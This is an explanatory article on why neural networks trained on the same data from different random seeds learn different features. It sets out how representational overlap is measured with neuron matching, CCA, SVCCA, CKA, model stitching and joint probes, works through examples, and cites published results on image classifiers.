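# Why neural networks trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features

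## What does it mean for two networks to learn different features?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object. A training run starts with random weights. An algorithm then passes a small batch of labelled examples through the network, computes how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this batch after batch, usually going through the whole training set many times. Each full pass is called an epoch.

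Retraining a network with the same data and design but new random choices produces different weights and almost the same accuracy. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. Such similar accuracy doesn't show whether the copies learned largely the same things or whether each learned some things of its own that work equally well. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a careful definition of "different", because two networks can differ in ways unrelated to what they learned.

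### What the seed controls

A seed is the starting number from which a computer generates the long sequence of random-looking numbers it uses to make random choices. The same seed gives the same sequence and, if the software and hardware also match, the same trained network. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists what depends on the sequence in a simple network: the starting weights, the order of the training examples in each epoch, and dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Image classifiers often add augmentation, which flips, shifts or crops each picture at random. The list is usually shorter for language models. *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of fifty training runs of small language models, uses "seed" for only the starting weights and the data order.

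Changing the seed does not change the dataset, the network's design, the training algorithm, or settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the weights is.

Which of the random choices varies makes surprisingly little difference. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, used separate seeds for starting weights, data order and augmentation, and trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.158 percentage points across runs that differed only in their starting weights and 0.160 across runs that differed in all three respects. Jordan then changed only a single weight, multiplying it by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, the altered network disagreed with its unaltered copy on 5.14% of the test images, while two networks with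 entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. Training amplifies almost any small difference, at least in long runs, so the seed does not seem to encode what the network will learn. In short runs, the variation from the separate sources did add up.

Loss and test accuracy appear throughout this subject. Loss is the error that training reduces. For a classifier it is commonly −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class: about 0.11 if a photograph of a car gets a 90% probability of "car", and 0.69 if it gets 50%. Test accuracy is the share of examples held back from training that the network labels correctly. Loss can change while accuracy stays the same. For example, if the probability of "car" drops from 90% to 60%, the loss on that photograph rises but the label is still correct.

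Networks trained from different seeds get nearly the same result on either score. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a three-billion-parameter language model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks. Even these small gaps may overstate the real differences between runs. When Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves, the best quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, which shows that most of their apparent advantage came from the particular test images.

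### Features, representations and probes

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation. A feature is a function of the input that the network computes and can use, such as a number that rises when wheels are visible. A single neuron may carry the feature, or it may lie along a direction across many neurons, meaning that a weighted sum of their activations gives the number. The features available at one layer make up that layer's representation. In practice, researchers record a representation as a table with one row for each input, one column for each neuron, and the activations in the cells, which is how *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines it.

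The standard tool for reading such a table is the linear probe. To test whether a layer represents wheels, a researcher freezes the network, collects the layer's activations for a few thousand photographs, labels each photograph "wheels" or "no wheels", and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new photographs, the presence of wheels can be read linearly from the layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the tool, applied it to the classes the network was trained to predict and found that they became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

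A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, therefore sets a stricter standard. A feature must predict the presence of a concept, which is all a probe tests, and turning the feature up or down must change the network's behaviour accordingly.

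### Four ways in which two networks can differ

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) introduces an example that much of this literature uses. A photograph of a car usually shows wheels, headlights and windows, and any one of them is enough to recognise the car, but the wheels may be hidden if the car faces the camera. Suppose two training runs that differ only in their seed produce car classifiers with equal test accuracy, but one relies on wheels and the other on headlights. The two classifiers can differ in their weights, in how they spread information over their neurons, in the information that a linear probe can read from them, and in their predictions.

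Their weights will differ, but this is very weak evidence of anything, because the wheel network alone has an enormous number of exact doubles. Take a hidden layer of two neurons. The first computes the weighted sum w₁·x of the input x, applies the nonlinear function σ and passes the result on with an outgoing weight a₁. The second does the same with w₂ and a₂. The output is

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x).

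Swapping w₁ with w₂ and a₁ with a₂ only changes the order of the two terms, so their sum stays the same for every input. If only w₁ and w₂ were swapped, the signal for wheels would pass through the wrong outgoing connection and the function would change. Ten neurons, together with their outgoing connections, can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same classifier. Li and colleagues therefore allowed themselves to reorder one network's neurons before comparing it with another.

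Reordering is the simplest of these symmetries. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists several more. If σ is the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged. So does copying a neuron and dividing its outgoing weights between the two copies.

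Two networks can also encode the same features in different combinations of neurons. Let u be the strength of the evidence for wheels and v the strength of the evidence for headlights. In one network, one neuron's activation is u and another's is v. In a second network, the two activations are u + v and u + 2v. A neuron-by-neuron comparison finds a wheel neuron only in the first network. But a linear probe can recover both features from either network, because in the second network u is twice the first activation minus the second, and v is the second minus the first. The next layer can recover them too, since it starts by taking weighted sums of the activations.

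Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in networks of two layers without the nonlinear function. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix Q,

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁),

so Q reshapes the hidden activations while the output stays put. The freedom is so large that they could pick weights for which the hidden activations of the training items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task. Once a nonlinear function stands between the layers, an arbitrary Q no longer leaves the output unchanged. One can still rescale neurons, copy them or add groups of neurons that cancel one another out, and Theiss and colleagues constructed pairs of nonlinear networks that compute exactly the same function and whose patterns of similarity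 between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. These are results about what can exist. Both papers also find conditions, such as keeping the weights as small as possible, under which most of the freedom disappears, so they do not settle how much of it ordinary training uses.

Sometimes a probe finds a feature in one network that it cannot find in the other. Suppose a probe for headlights succeeds on a layer of the headlight network but does no better than guessing on the same layer of the wheel network. Neither reordering the neurons nor mixing them by an invertible linear map can explain this, because the probe would have undone either change. The two networks have learned different features, rather than the same features arranged differently, and this is mainly what people mean when they ask whether seeds lead to different features.

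The definition counts only what a linear probe can read because information can be present without being easy to use. The pixels of the photograph already contain the headlights, and a layer may preserve that information in a form that later layers would need much more processing to use. A definition that counts all information ignores this difference. One such definition, in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), treats two representations as similar when they contain exactly the same information about the input. Linear readability is closer to what the common similarity scores capture. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that several of these scores measure how well the best linear readouts from two networks agree, on average over many possible tasks.

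Something like the car example does occur under controlled conditions. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained image classifiers on artificial pictures in which two properties, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly. After training, one property was always much easier to decode than the other, which was sometimes harder to decode than in an untrained network. But colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture, in both of the designs for which the ranking was reported. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a network can neglect a perfectly predictive feature, but not the claim that the seed determines which feature it neglects. For the seed to determine that, the competing features presumably have to be about equally easy to learn.

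Finally, the two classifiers can differ in their predictions. They agree on most photographs, since wheels and headlights are both in view, but the headlight network is right about the head-on car and the wheel network may not be. Predictions don't always reveal which features a network has learned, because it may represent headlights well and give them little weight in its final layer. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes the same point about pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When a network classifies such a picture by its texture, its inner layers may still encode the shape. Klabunde and colleagues note that similar outputs on one set of inputs may also mean only that the inputs were easy. They do allow the firm inference that two networks' representations must differ somewhere if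 their outputs differ and the final layer cannot account for the difference.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks from different seeds and made heat maps of the image regions each network used to classify photographs of cars. The networks relied on different parts of the same car. The maps show which features drove the decisions, but a probe might still have found the other features in each network.

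### Why averaging poses a puzzle

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged. If the wheel network gives the head-on car a 40% probability of being a car and the headlight network gives it 90%, the average is 65% and the ensemble classifies it as a car. Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the effect with a thought experiment, the informal version of what they call multi-view data, in which eighty of every hundred car photographs show both features, ten show only wheels and ten show only headlights. Each network classifies ninety correctly and fails on a different ten. Their average can get all hundred right, as long as the network that detects its feature is more confident than the one that does not.

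A related technique, distillation, trains one network to match the outputs of another network or of an ensemble. In an example from Microsoft Research, the target for a picture of a cat becomes something like "80% cat + 10% dog + 10% car" instead of "100% cat".

Averaging the outputs of several networks also improves accuracy on real data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of a large image classifier, with the same design and settings, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. The copies had a mean test accuracy of 81.51% with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 84.69%. All ten fitted the training data almost perfectly and had almost the same test accuracy, so the gain did not come from making up for a failed copy. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that varying either the starting weights or the data order alone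 was enough for most of the gain from an ensemble of language models.

Averaging the outputs of ten identical networks would gain nothing, so the networks must differ even though they are equally accurate. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that they must have learned different sets of features. The gain establishes only that their predictions differ, and there is some reason to doubt that a few large features like wheels and headlights account for it. If they did, networks would tend to get related images wrong together. In the thought experiment, half of all seeds yield a network that misses head-on cars, so two such photographs would both be classified correctly in half of the runs, compared with a quarter if errors were independent. Jordan tested for such links across 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10 and found that only five of nearly fifty million pairs of test images departed from independence by more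 than two percentage points. Runs differed more on images unlike the training data. For a thousand networks trained on ImageNet photographs, Jordan estimated that true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Differences in what the networks learned may therefore matter more on unfamiliar inputs than on the standard test.

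## How is the overlap between two networks' features measured?

Researchers measure overlap by feeding the same inputs to two trained networks, recording the activations of one layer in each, and computing how closely the two sets of activations correspond. The measures differ mainly in what they ignore, which ranges from only the order and scale of the neurons to everything except the final predictions. As a result, different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of networks.

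Let a, b and c be features that vary independently across the inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Consider three networks with two neurons each. Network 1 has activations a and b, network 2 has (a+b)/√2 and (a−b)/√2, and network 3 has a and c. Networks 1 and 2 hold the same information, because the sum of network 2's activations divided by √2 is a, and their difference divided by √2 is b. Networks 1 and 3 share only a. A good measure of shared features should rate networks 1 and 2 as identical and networks 1 and 3 as half alike.

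### Matching neurons

The most literal approach looks for the same neuron in both networks. Let x be the activation of a neuron in one network and y the activation of a neuron in the other, with means μₓ and μᵧ and standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ. Their correlation is

r = E[(x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ)] / (σₓσᵧ),

where E is the average over inputs. It is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Li and colleagues used these correlations in two ways. In the first, each neuron takes its best match in the other network, so several neurons may share a partner. In the second, every neuron must have a partner of its own, and an algorithm finds the pairing with the largest total correlation.

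One-to-one pairing can make a feature look missing when it isn't. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six neurons to represent faces and another that uses five. Five pairs match well, and the sixth neuron ends up with an almost unrelated partner. They also repeated the matching with mutual information, which picks up nonlinear relations. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so measuring only linear relations doesn't seem to be the main weakness.

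Mixing is a bigger problem, because it can lower correlations even when two networks carry the same information. In the example, no neuron of network 1 correlates with a neuron of network 2 at more than 1/√2, or 0.71. Between networks 1 and 3, the best matches are 1 for a and 0 for b, an average of 0.5. Networks 1 and 2 therefore score only 0.21 higher than networks 1 and 3, although the first pair carries identical information and the second shares only half. In wider layers, the pair with identical information can even score lower. If one network gives each of 64 features its own neuron and another spreads every feature evenly over 64 neurons, no correlation exceeds 0.125, although a linear readout recovers all 64 features from either network. A poor match is therefore only weak evidence that two networks don't share a feature, though a close match is good evidence that they do.

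Sparse prediction allows for some mixing. It predicts each neuron y in one network from a weighted sum of the neurons xᵢ in the other, choosing the weights wᵢ to minimise

E[(y − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)²] + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the number of nonzero weights shows how many neurons the prediction needs. With a small λ, two neurons of network 1 predict each neuron of network 2 almost perfectly, but nothing in network 1 predicts c. Li and colleagues first rescaled all neurons to the same standard deviation, because the most active ones would otherwise have dominated the error.

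The method fails when a neuron in one network corresponds to a mixture of many neurons in the other. In the 64-neuron case, if the penalty leaves only five weights, the prediction can explain at most 5/64 of a neuron's variance, or about 8%. The fitting can also fail. In the third layer, Li and colleagues got an average error of 0.434 without a penalty and 0.383 with a mild one. The best unpenalised map should fit at least as well as any penalised map, so either the training stopped too early or the map overfitted. They did not draw strong conclusions about the deeper layers, where a high error could reflect either unique features or a poor map.

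### Comparing subspaces

The next layer can undo invertible linear mixing of a layer's neurons, so subspace measures compare all the weighted sums that can be formed from each layer's activations. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) call two groups of neurons, one from each network, a match if weighted sums of either group reproduce every neuron in the other. The match can be exact or allow a relative error up to a chosen ε. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with both whole layers and repeatedly deletes any neuron that the remaining neurons of the other network cannot reproduce. The score is the fraction of all neurons that remain.

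This gives the desired answers in the example. All four neurons of networks 1 and 2 survive, while for networks 1 and 3 only the two copies of a survive, a score of 0.5. But suppose network 3 mixes its features as network 2 does, into (a+c)/√2 and (a−c)/√2. Network 1 can't reproduce either neuron, because half the variance of each comes from c. The algorithm deletes both, which leaves nothing to reproduce a, so the score falls to 0 even though the two networks still share a. Wang and colleagues found scores close to zero in most convolutional layers of real networks, and asked whether the networks had learned different things or subspace matching was a bad metric. The mixed version of network 3 shows how the metric could miss features that two networks share.

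Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this problem by comparing directions instead of neurons. It finds one weighted sum from each network such that the two correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The usual score is the mean of these correlations,

ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p,

where p is the number of neurons in the smaller layer. Networks 1 and 2 have canonical correlations of 1 and 1. Networks 1 and 3 have 1 and 0, so the mean is 0.5, and mixing network 3's neurons doesn't change it.

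CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear mixing of a layer's neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that no measure with this property can distinguish between layers that have as many linearly independent neurons as there are inputs. With 1,000 such neurons and 1,000 photographs, weighted sums of the neurons' activations can produce any list of 1,000 numbers, so even a layer of random numbers matches the original layer perfectly. CCA also weights a direction that carries only faint noise the same as one that carries a strong signal.

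Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, therefore filter each layer first. They keep the directions of greatest variance, usually enough to account for 99% of the total, and apply CCA to those. They argue that many of the discarded directions are mostly noise. As evidence, they show that a network classified CIFAR-10 images almost as accurately when a layer of 512 neurons was restricted to the top 25 directions that SVCCA found.

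Filtering by variance can also discard features. If the variance of feature a is raised to 100 while b and c stay at 1, the networks share the same features as before, but a now accounts for 100/101, or 99.01%, of the variance in networks 1 and 3. SVCCA then drops b and c, compares a with a, and returns a perfect score of 1.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, has become the most common measure. It starts from the similarities between inputs. For each network, one computes how similar the activations are for every pair of photographs, and CKA measures how well the two resulting tables agree. The linear version needs only the activation tables X and Y, with one row per input and each column shifted to have mean zero:

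CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Here each entry of YᵀX is the product of one neuron's activation in one network and one neuron's activation in the other, summed over the inputs, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it, so CKA is invariant to fewer transformations than CCA.

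When all variances are 1 and each product is divided by the number of inputs, XᵀX and YᵀY are identity matrices for networks 1 and 2, and CKA is 1. For networks 1 and 3, the only nonzero entry of YᵀX comes from a and equals 1, and the denominator is √2 · √2 = 2, so CKA is 0.5, the same as the mean canonical correlation. When a has variance 100, the numerator becomes 100² = 10,000 and the denominator becomes 100² + 1² = 10,001. CKA rises to 0.9999, although b and c are still not shared.

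This happens because CKA weights each direction by its variance in both networks, so a shared direction's variance is squared. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived a formula for a representation whose directions have variances λᵢ. If noise replaces one direction, CKA with the original is approximately the sum of the other λᵢ² divided by the sum of all λᵢ². They confirmed this on five sets of brain recordings. The angular Procrustes score is more sensitive to weak directions. It measures the angle that remains after rotating one representation as closely as possible onto the other, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. For networks 1 and 3 with the strong a, the score is 0.91.

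CKA can be high even when one representation lacks features found in the other. Cloos and colleagues adjusted random noise to make it as similar as possible to recordings from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. On one dataset, CKA approached its maximum, yet a decoder was worse at identifying which of the two the monkey was attending to from the adjusted noise than from the real recordings.

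Networks learn features with very unequal variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report an easy, linear property of its input and a hard, nonlinear one, and reported both perfectly on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. CKA's squared weighting would turn this tenfold difference into a hundredfold one. By a related measure that also compares similarities between inputs, the network looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even look less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that a network can compute a nonlinear property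 in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another.

A low score can mislead too. If we add a third neuron to network 1, with variance 100 and unrelated to a and b, the enlarged network still contains everything in the original, but the CKA between the two is only 0.014. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) mentions a similar weakness, that CKA changes when the activations for a fixed subset of inputs all move by the same amount. *Geometric Stability* (2026) cites evidence that CKA can change substantially while a network's behaviour does not.

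The best argument for CKA is a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten networks, each with ten layers, from different starting weights and checked whether each layer was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, SVCCA at most 15.1% and mean canonical correlation 1.4%. On transformers, the design behind most language models, all the measures did reasonably well. The test shows that CKA can match corresponding layers, but not that it would detect a missing weak feature, because a measure could pass by detecting a few strong directions that all seeds share.

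Recent criticism has focused on scores reported without a baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated representations get a positive CKA, which grows with the ratio of neurons to inputs. For two layers of 1,000 neurons each, filled with independent random noise, the standard formula gives about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.09 on 10,000. Taking the best score over many pairs of layers inflates the result further.

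Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its response to one photograph is paired with the other network's response to a different one, and recompute the score many times. If τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)),

where s is the original score. A CKA of 0.6 with τ = 0.5 becomes 0.2. For CKA, this closely reproduces the effect of the formula in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), but it works for other measures as well.

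Calibration weakened the CKA evidence for a prominent earlier finding that image models and language models become more alike as the language models improve. In the data of Gröger and colleagues, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours, which counts how many of an input's ten nearest inputs in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cautions against reading too much into such a contrast. Two representations can rank all distances between inputs in the same order and still fail a CKA test because one stretches long distances more than short ones.

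Networks that differ only in their random seed have the same width, so this inflation raises all their scores similarly. It matters more for claims that wider networks learn more similar features.

### Stitching networks together

Stitching measures whether one network can use another's features. One takes the first layers of network B and the remaining layers of network A, freezes both, and trains a simple layer s between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

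minₛ L(A₍later₎ ∘ s ∘ B₍early₎) − L(A),

where L is the loss or error rate and ∘ means that one part feeds the next. A penalty of three percentage points has a plain meaning, which a CKA of 0.8 lacks: replacing A's early layers with B's costs three points of accuracy. The penalty is also unaffected by loud but useless neurons, since the stitching layer can give them zero weight. It can differ between the two directions, and it is negative when B's features serve A better than A's own. In their experiments, networks with different starting weights could replace one another's layers at little cost, even in cases where CKA was low.

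A low stitching penalty shows that B's features are good enough for A's later layers, but not that the two networks have the same features. For example, if one car classifier relies on wheels and another on headlights, a stitching layer can feed the wheel signal into the headlight network's later layers in place of the headlight signal. As long as the photographs show both wheels and headlights, accuracy doesn't drop, so the penalty is zero even though the networks share no features.

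Two studies suggest that stitching can succeed even when the networks' representations differ. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, obtained high accuracy when they fed a late layer of one network into a much earlier position in another, and suggested that the stitching layer finds different representations that happen to work. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched image classifiers to networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data, and to clustered random noise. This probably works because, when a representation already separates inputs into groups, a simple map can send each group to a region that the receiving network assigns to one of its classes.

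This weakens the case for treating stitching as a test of shared features, and later work has tried to make the test stricter. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the failure to ordinary stitching, which ignores which input changes leave each network's response the same. It finds that training the stitching layer only on the final output can be too lenient, while training it to reproduce A's activations can be too strict, because later layers may not use all of them. As a compromise, it trains the stitched network to imitate A's activations from the stitching point up to the last hidden layer.

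### Probing the joined representations

Joining the two representations tests for missing features more directly. One freezes both networks, concatenates their activations for each input, and trains one linear probe on the combined activations and one on each network's activations alone. If L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the separate probes on new inputs and L₁₂ is the loss of the joint probe, then L₁ − L₁₂ measures what the second network adds to the first, and L₂ − L₁₂ measures what the first adds to the second. Li and colleagues suggested a related procedure for future work, which would join the features of several networks, delete those that overlap heavily, and continue training.

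To apply it to the example, suppose a, b and c follow normal distributions, and an input belongs to the positive class when a/σ + b + c is greater than zero, where σ is the standard deviation of a. The best probe on network 1 uses a/σ + b and is right 80.4% of the time, as is the best probe on network 3, which uses a/σ + c. Joining networks 1 and 3 raises accuracy to 100%, whether a has variance 1 or 100, while joining networks 1 and 2 leaves it at 80.4%.

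The other measures show how similar two representations are, but not whether their differences are useful. If joining the two networks' features improves a linear probe's performance, the second network contains task-relevant information that no linear readout of the first can supply. Like neuron order and mixing, differences in variance don't affect the best possible probe, because it can multiply a weak signal by a large weight. In practice, a penalty on large weights will suppress weak features unless one rescales the directions first.

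The result applies only to the task and data used. If the class depended on a alone, joining networks 1 and 3 would not help, although b and c would still be unshared. If every photograph of a car showed both wheels and headlights, a headlight feature would add nothing to a wheel feature, but it would help if the data included cars with hidden wheels. A probe for class labels is also of little use in early layers, where the classes are still hard to separate, though a probe for edges or colours might find differences there.

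### Disagreement between predictions

The simplest measure is the share of test inputs that two networks label differently. It is based only on the networks' outputs, not their hidden layers, and it depends on their accuracy. Two networks that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on at most 20%, which happens when they never fail on the same input. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18% or slightly more. A disagreement rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rates that are possible at the networks' accuracies.

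In the example, the best classifiers on networks 1 and 3 give opposite answers on a third of all inputs, even when CKA is 0.9999. But two networks may disagree only because their final layers differ, and they can also agree while using different features.

The table gives the results for the three networks. The neuron match is the average best match for network 1's neurons, and the last two rows show results on the classification task above.

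| Measure | Networks 1 and 2 | Networks 1 and 3 | Networks 1 and 3, a with variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neuron match | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest subspace match | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| Angular Procrustes score | 1 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Probe accuracy, network 1 alone and joined | 80.4%, 80.4% | 80.4%, 100% | 80.4%, 100% |
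| Disagreement | 0% | 33% | 33% |

The true overlap between real networks' features is unknown, and different measures recover different kinds of structure. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that combining several measures identified families of models better than any single measure, but only the individual measures showed which property made two models similar.

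### Controls

Cloos and colleagues found no fixed threshold for a good score. In one set of brain recordings, an angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough to recover most of the task information, while another set required a score above 0.8. Interpreting a score therefore requires other comparisons made on the same inputs with the same procedure.

Comparing untrained networks shows how much overlap comes from the design and the inputs alone, which can be a lot. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, matched neurons one to one and found that, at all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Without that comparison, a moderate match between trained networks could be mistaken for evidence that training leads to the same neurons. In stitching, an untrained network can be used to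 measure how much the stitching layer achieves by itself, a use that *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for untrained early layers, especially when they replaced many layers. When they retrained all the later layers instead of a single stitching layer, the result could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. The shuffling test of Gröger and colleagues doesn't replace this control, because two untrained networks given the same photographs already have related activations.

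Comparing a trained network with an exact copy of itself shows what result a method gives when the features are identical. CKA gives exactly 1, but methods that involve training may fall short of a perfect match. If Li and colleagues had predicted a deep layer from its own copy and still got a large error, the fitting would have been at fault. A copy should add nothing to the joined probe, but it can change the result if the probe penalises squared weights, because splitting a weight equally between two identical neurons halves the penalty. A gain from a different seed therefore has to exceed the gain from a copy to be evidence of different features.

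Another objection to the joined probe is that a single wider network might have learned everything the pair contains. Two layers of 512 neurons give the probe 1,024 inputs, so the control is a single network with 1,024 neurons in that layer. If the probe still does better on the pair, the gain comes from separate training and not merely from having more neurons. The comparison is slightly uneven, because doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights between layers, while training a second network only doubles it.

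## How much do networks trained from different seeds differ?

Networks trained from different seeds have few closely matching neurons beyond their first layers, and they disagree on a modest share of ordinary test inputs. They look more alike when the comparison is between small groups of neurons, or between the information a probe can extract from each whole network. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from networks that are small by current standards, so it is a better guide to the pattern of differences in today's largest models than to how large those differences are.

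### Neurons in image classifiers

In 2015, Li and colleagues compared four ImageNet classifiers that followed AlexNet, a 2012 design that begins with five convolutional layers. Each neuron in these layers applies one small filter at every position in the image.

In the first layer, some neurons had an almost exact match in the other network, with a correlation of nearly 1, while for others the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3. Networks were most alike in their first layers and least alike in their fourth. The share of neurons without any match above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

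Some of the poorly matched neurons were mixtures of a few neurons in the other network. In the second layer, weighted sums of 2.5 neurons on average predicted the other network's neurons with an error of 0.392, only slightly worse than the 0.372 from sums over the whole layer. Li and colleagues also found small clusters, such as four neurons in each network, that seemed to span nearly the same subspace. They concluded that the networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but different basis vectors, meaning that a small group of neurons in each network can express the same features but divides them differently among its neurons.

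The evidence for shared subspaces is much better in the early layers. In the first layer, the whole-layer prediction had an error of 0.170, compared with 0.517 when a heavy penalty suppressed most of the weights. In the fourth layer, the errors were 0.478 and 0.488, so using the whole layer barely reduced the error. It remained unclear whether the deeper layers also shared subspaces.

In 2018, Wang and colleagues applied a stricter test to two later designs, VGG and ResNet. They trained five networks for each experiment and searched every pair of networks for groups of neurons that could reproduce each other's activations. In most convolutional layers, very few neurons belonged to such groups, and in the deeper networks almost none did. The result varied little from pair to pair, so one unusual seed can't explain it.

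The layers nearest the input and the output sometimes matched better, but Wang and colleagues did not count this as strong evidence of shared learning. Filters near the input have few parameters, so they have little room to differ. Layers near the output of two accurate networks have to be similar because the networks give mostly the same answers. For an ImageNet network with relatively low accuracy, the match did not improve near the output, which fits this explanation. Even where two layers matched well as a whole, small groups of neurons within them rarely did.

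The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they use very different thresholds. A correlation of 0.5 means that one neuron accounts for 25% of another's variance. The subspace test, even with a lenient relative error of 0.5, requires the other network's neurons to account for about 75% of a neuron's variance. The near-zero scores therefore rule out large groups of closely matching neurons, but two layers could still share many features.

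It matters a great deal which directions a network's neurons represent, but there are many good choices, and different seeds arrive at different ones. Brown and colleagues tested whether the directions matter in 2023, using a network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated the weighted sums that one layer's neurons compute, froze that layer, and retrained the layers after it. They then did the same with the next layer, and so on. The later layers could not compensate for the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

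Much of the mismatch in later layers may begin in the early ones. Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of layers from one network into another, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. The neurons of the two networks then matched much better, both in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and in a transformer trained on ImageNet. Both designs add each block's input to its output, so the signal from the early layers reaches all the later ones directly.

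### Predictions of image classifiers

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested whether networks trained from different seeds compute different functions. They trained three convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and counted the images that two networks labeled differently. Copies of a network saved at different times in one run mostly agreed. The final networks from different seeds disagreed considerably more, although they were about equally accurate.

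Training from a new seed was also the best way to get an accurate network that made different predictions. Fort and colleagues tried altering a trained network in several ways, such as moving its weights in random directions or switching off random neurons. The altered networks either gave nearly the same predictions as the original or lost accuracy. The advantage of a new seed was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

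Different seeds still make many of the same mistakes. If two networks each have accuracy a on C classes, and their errors are independent, they disagree on a fraction

d = 2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²(C − 2)/(C − 1)

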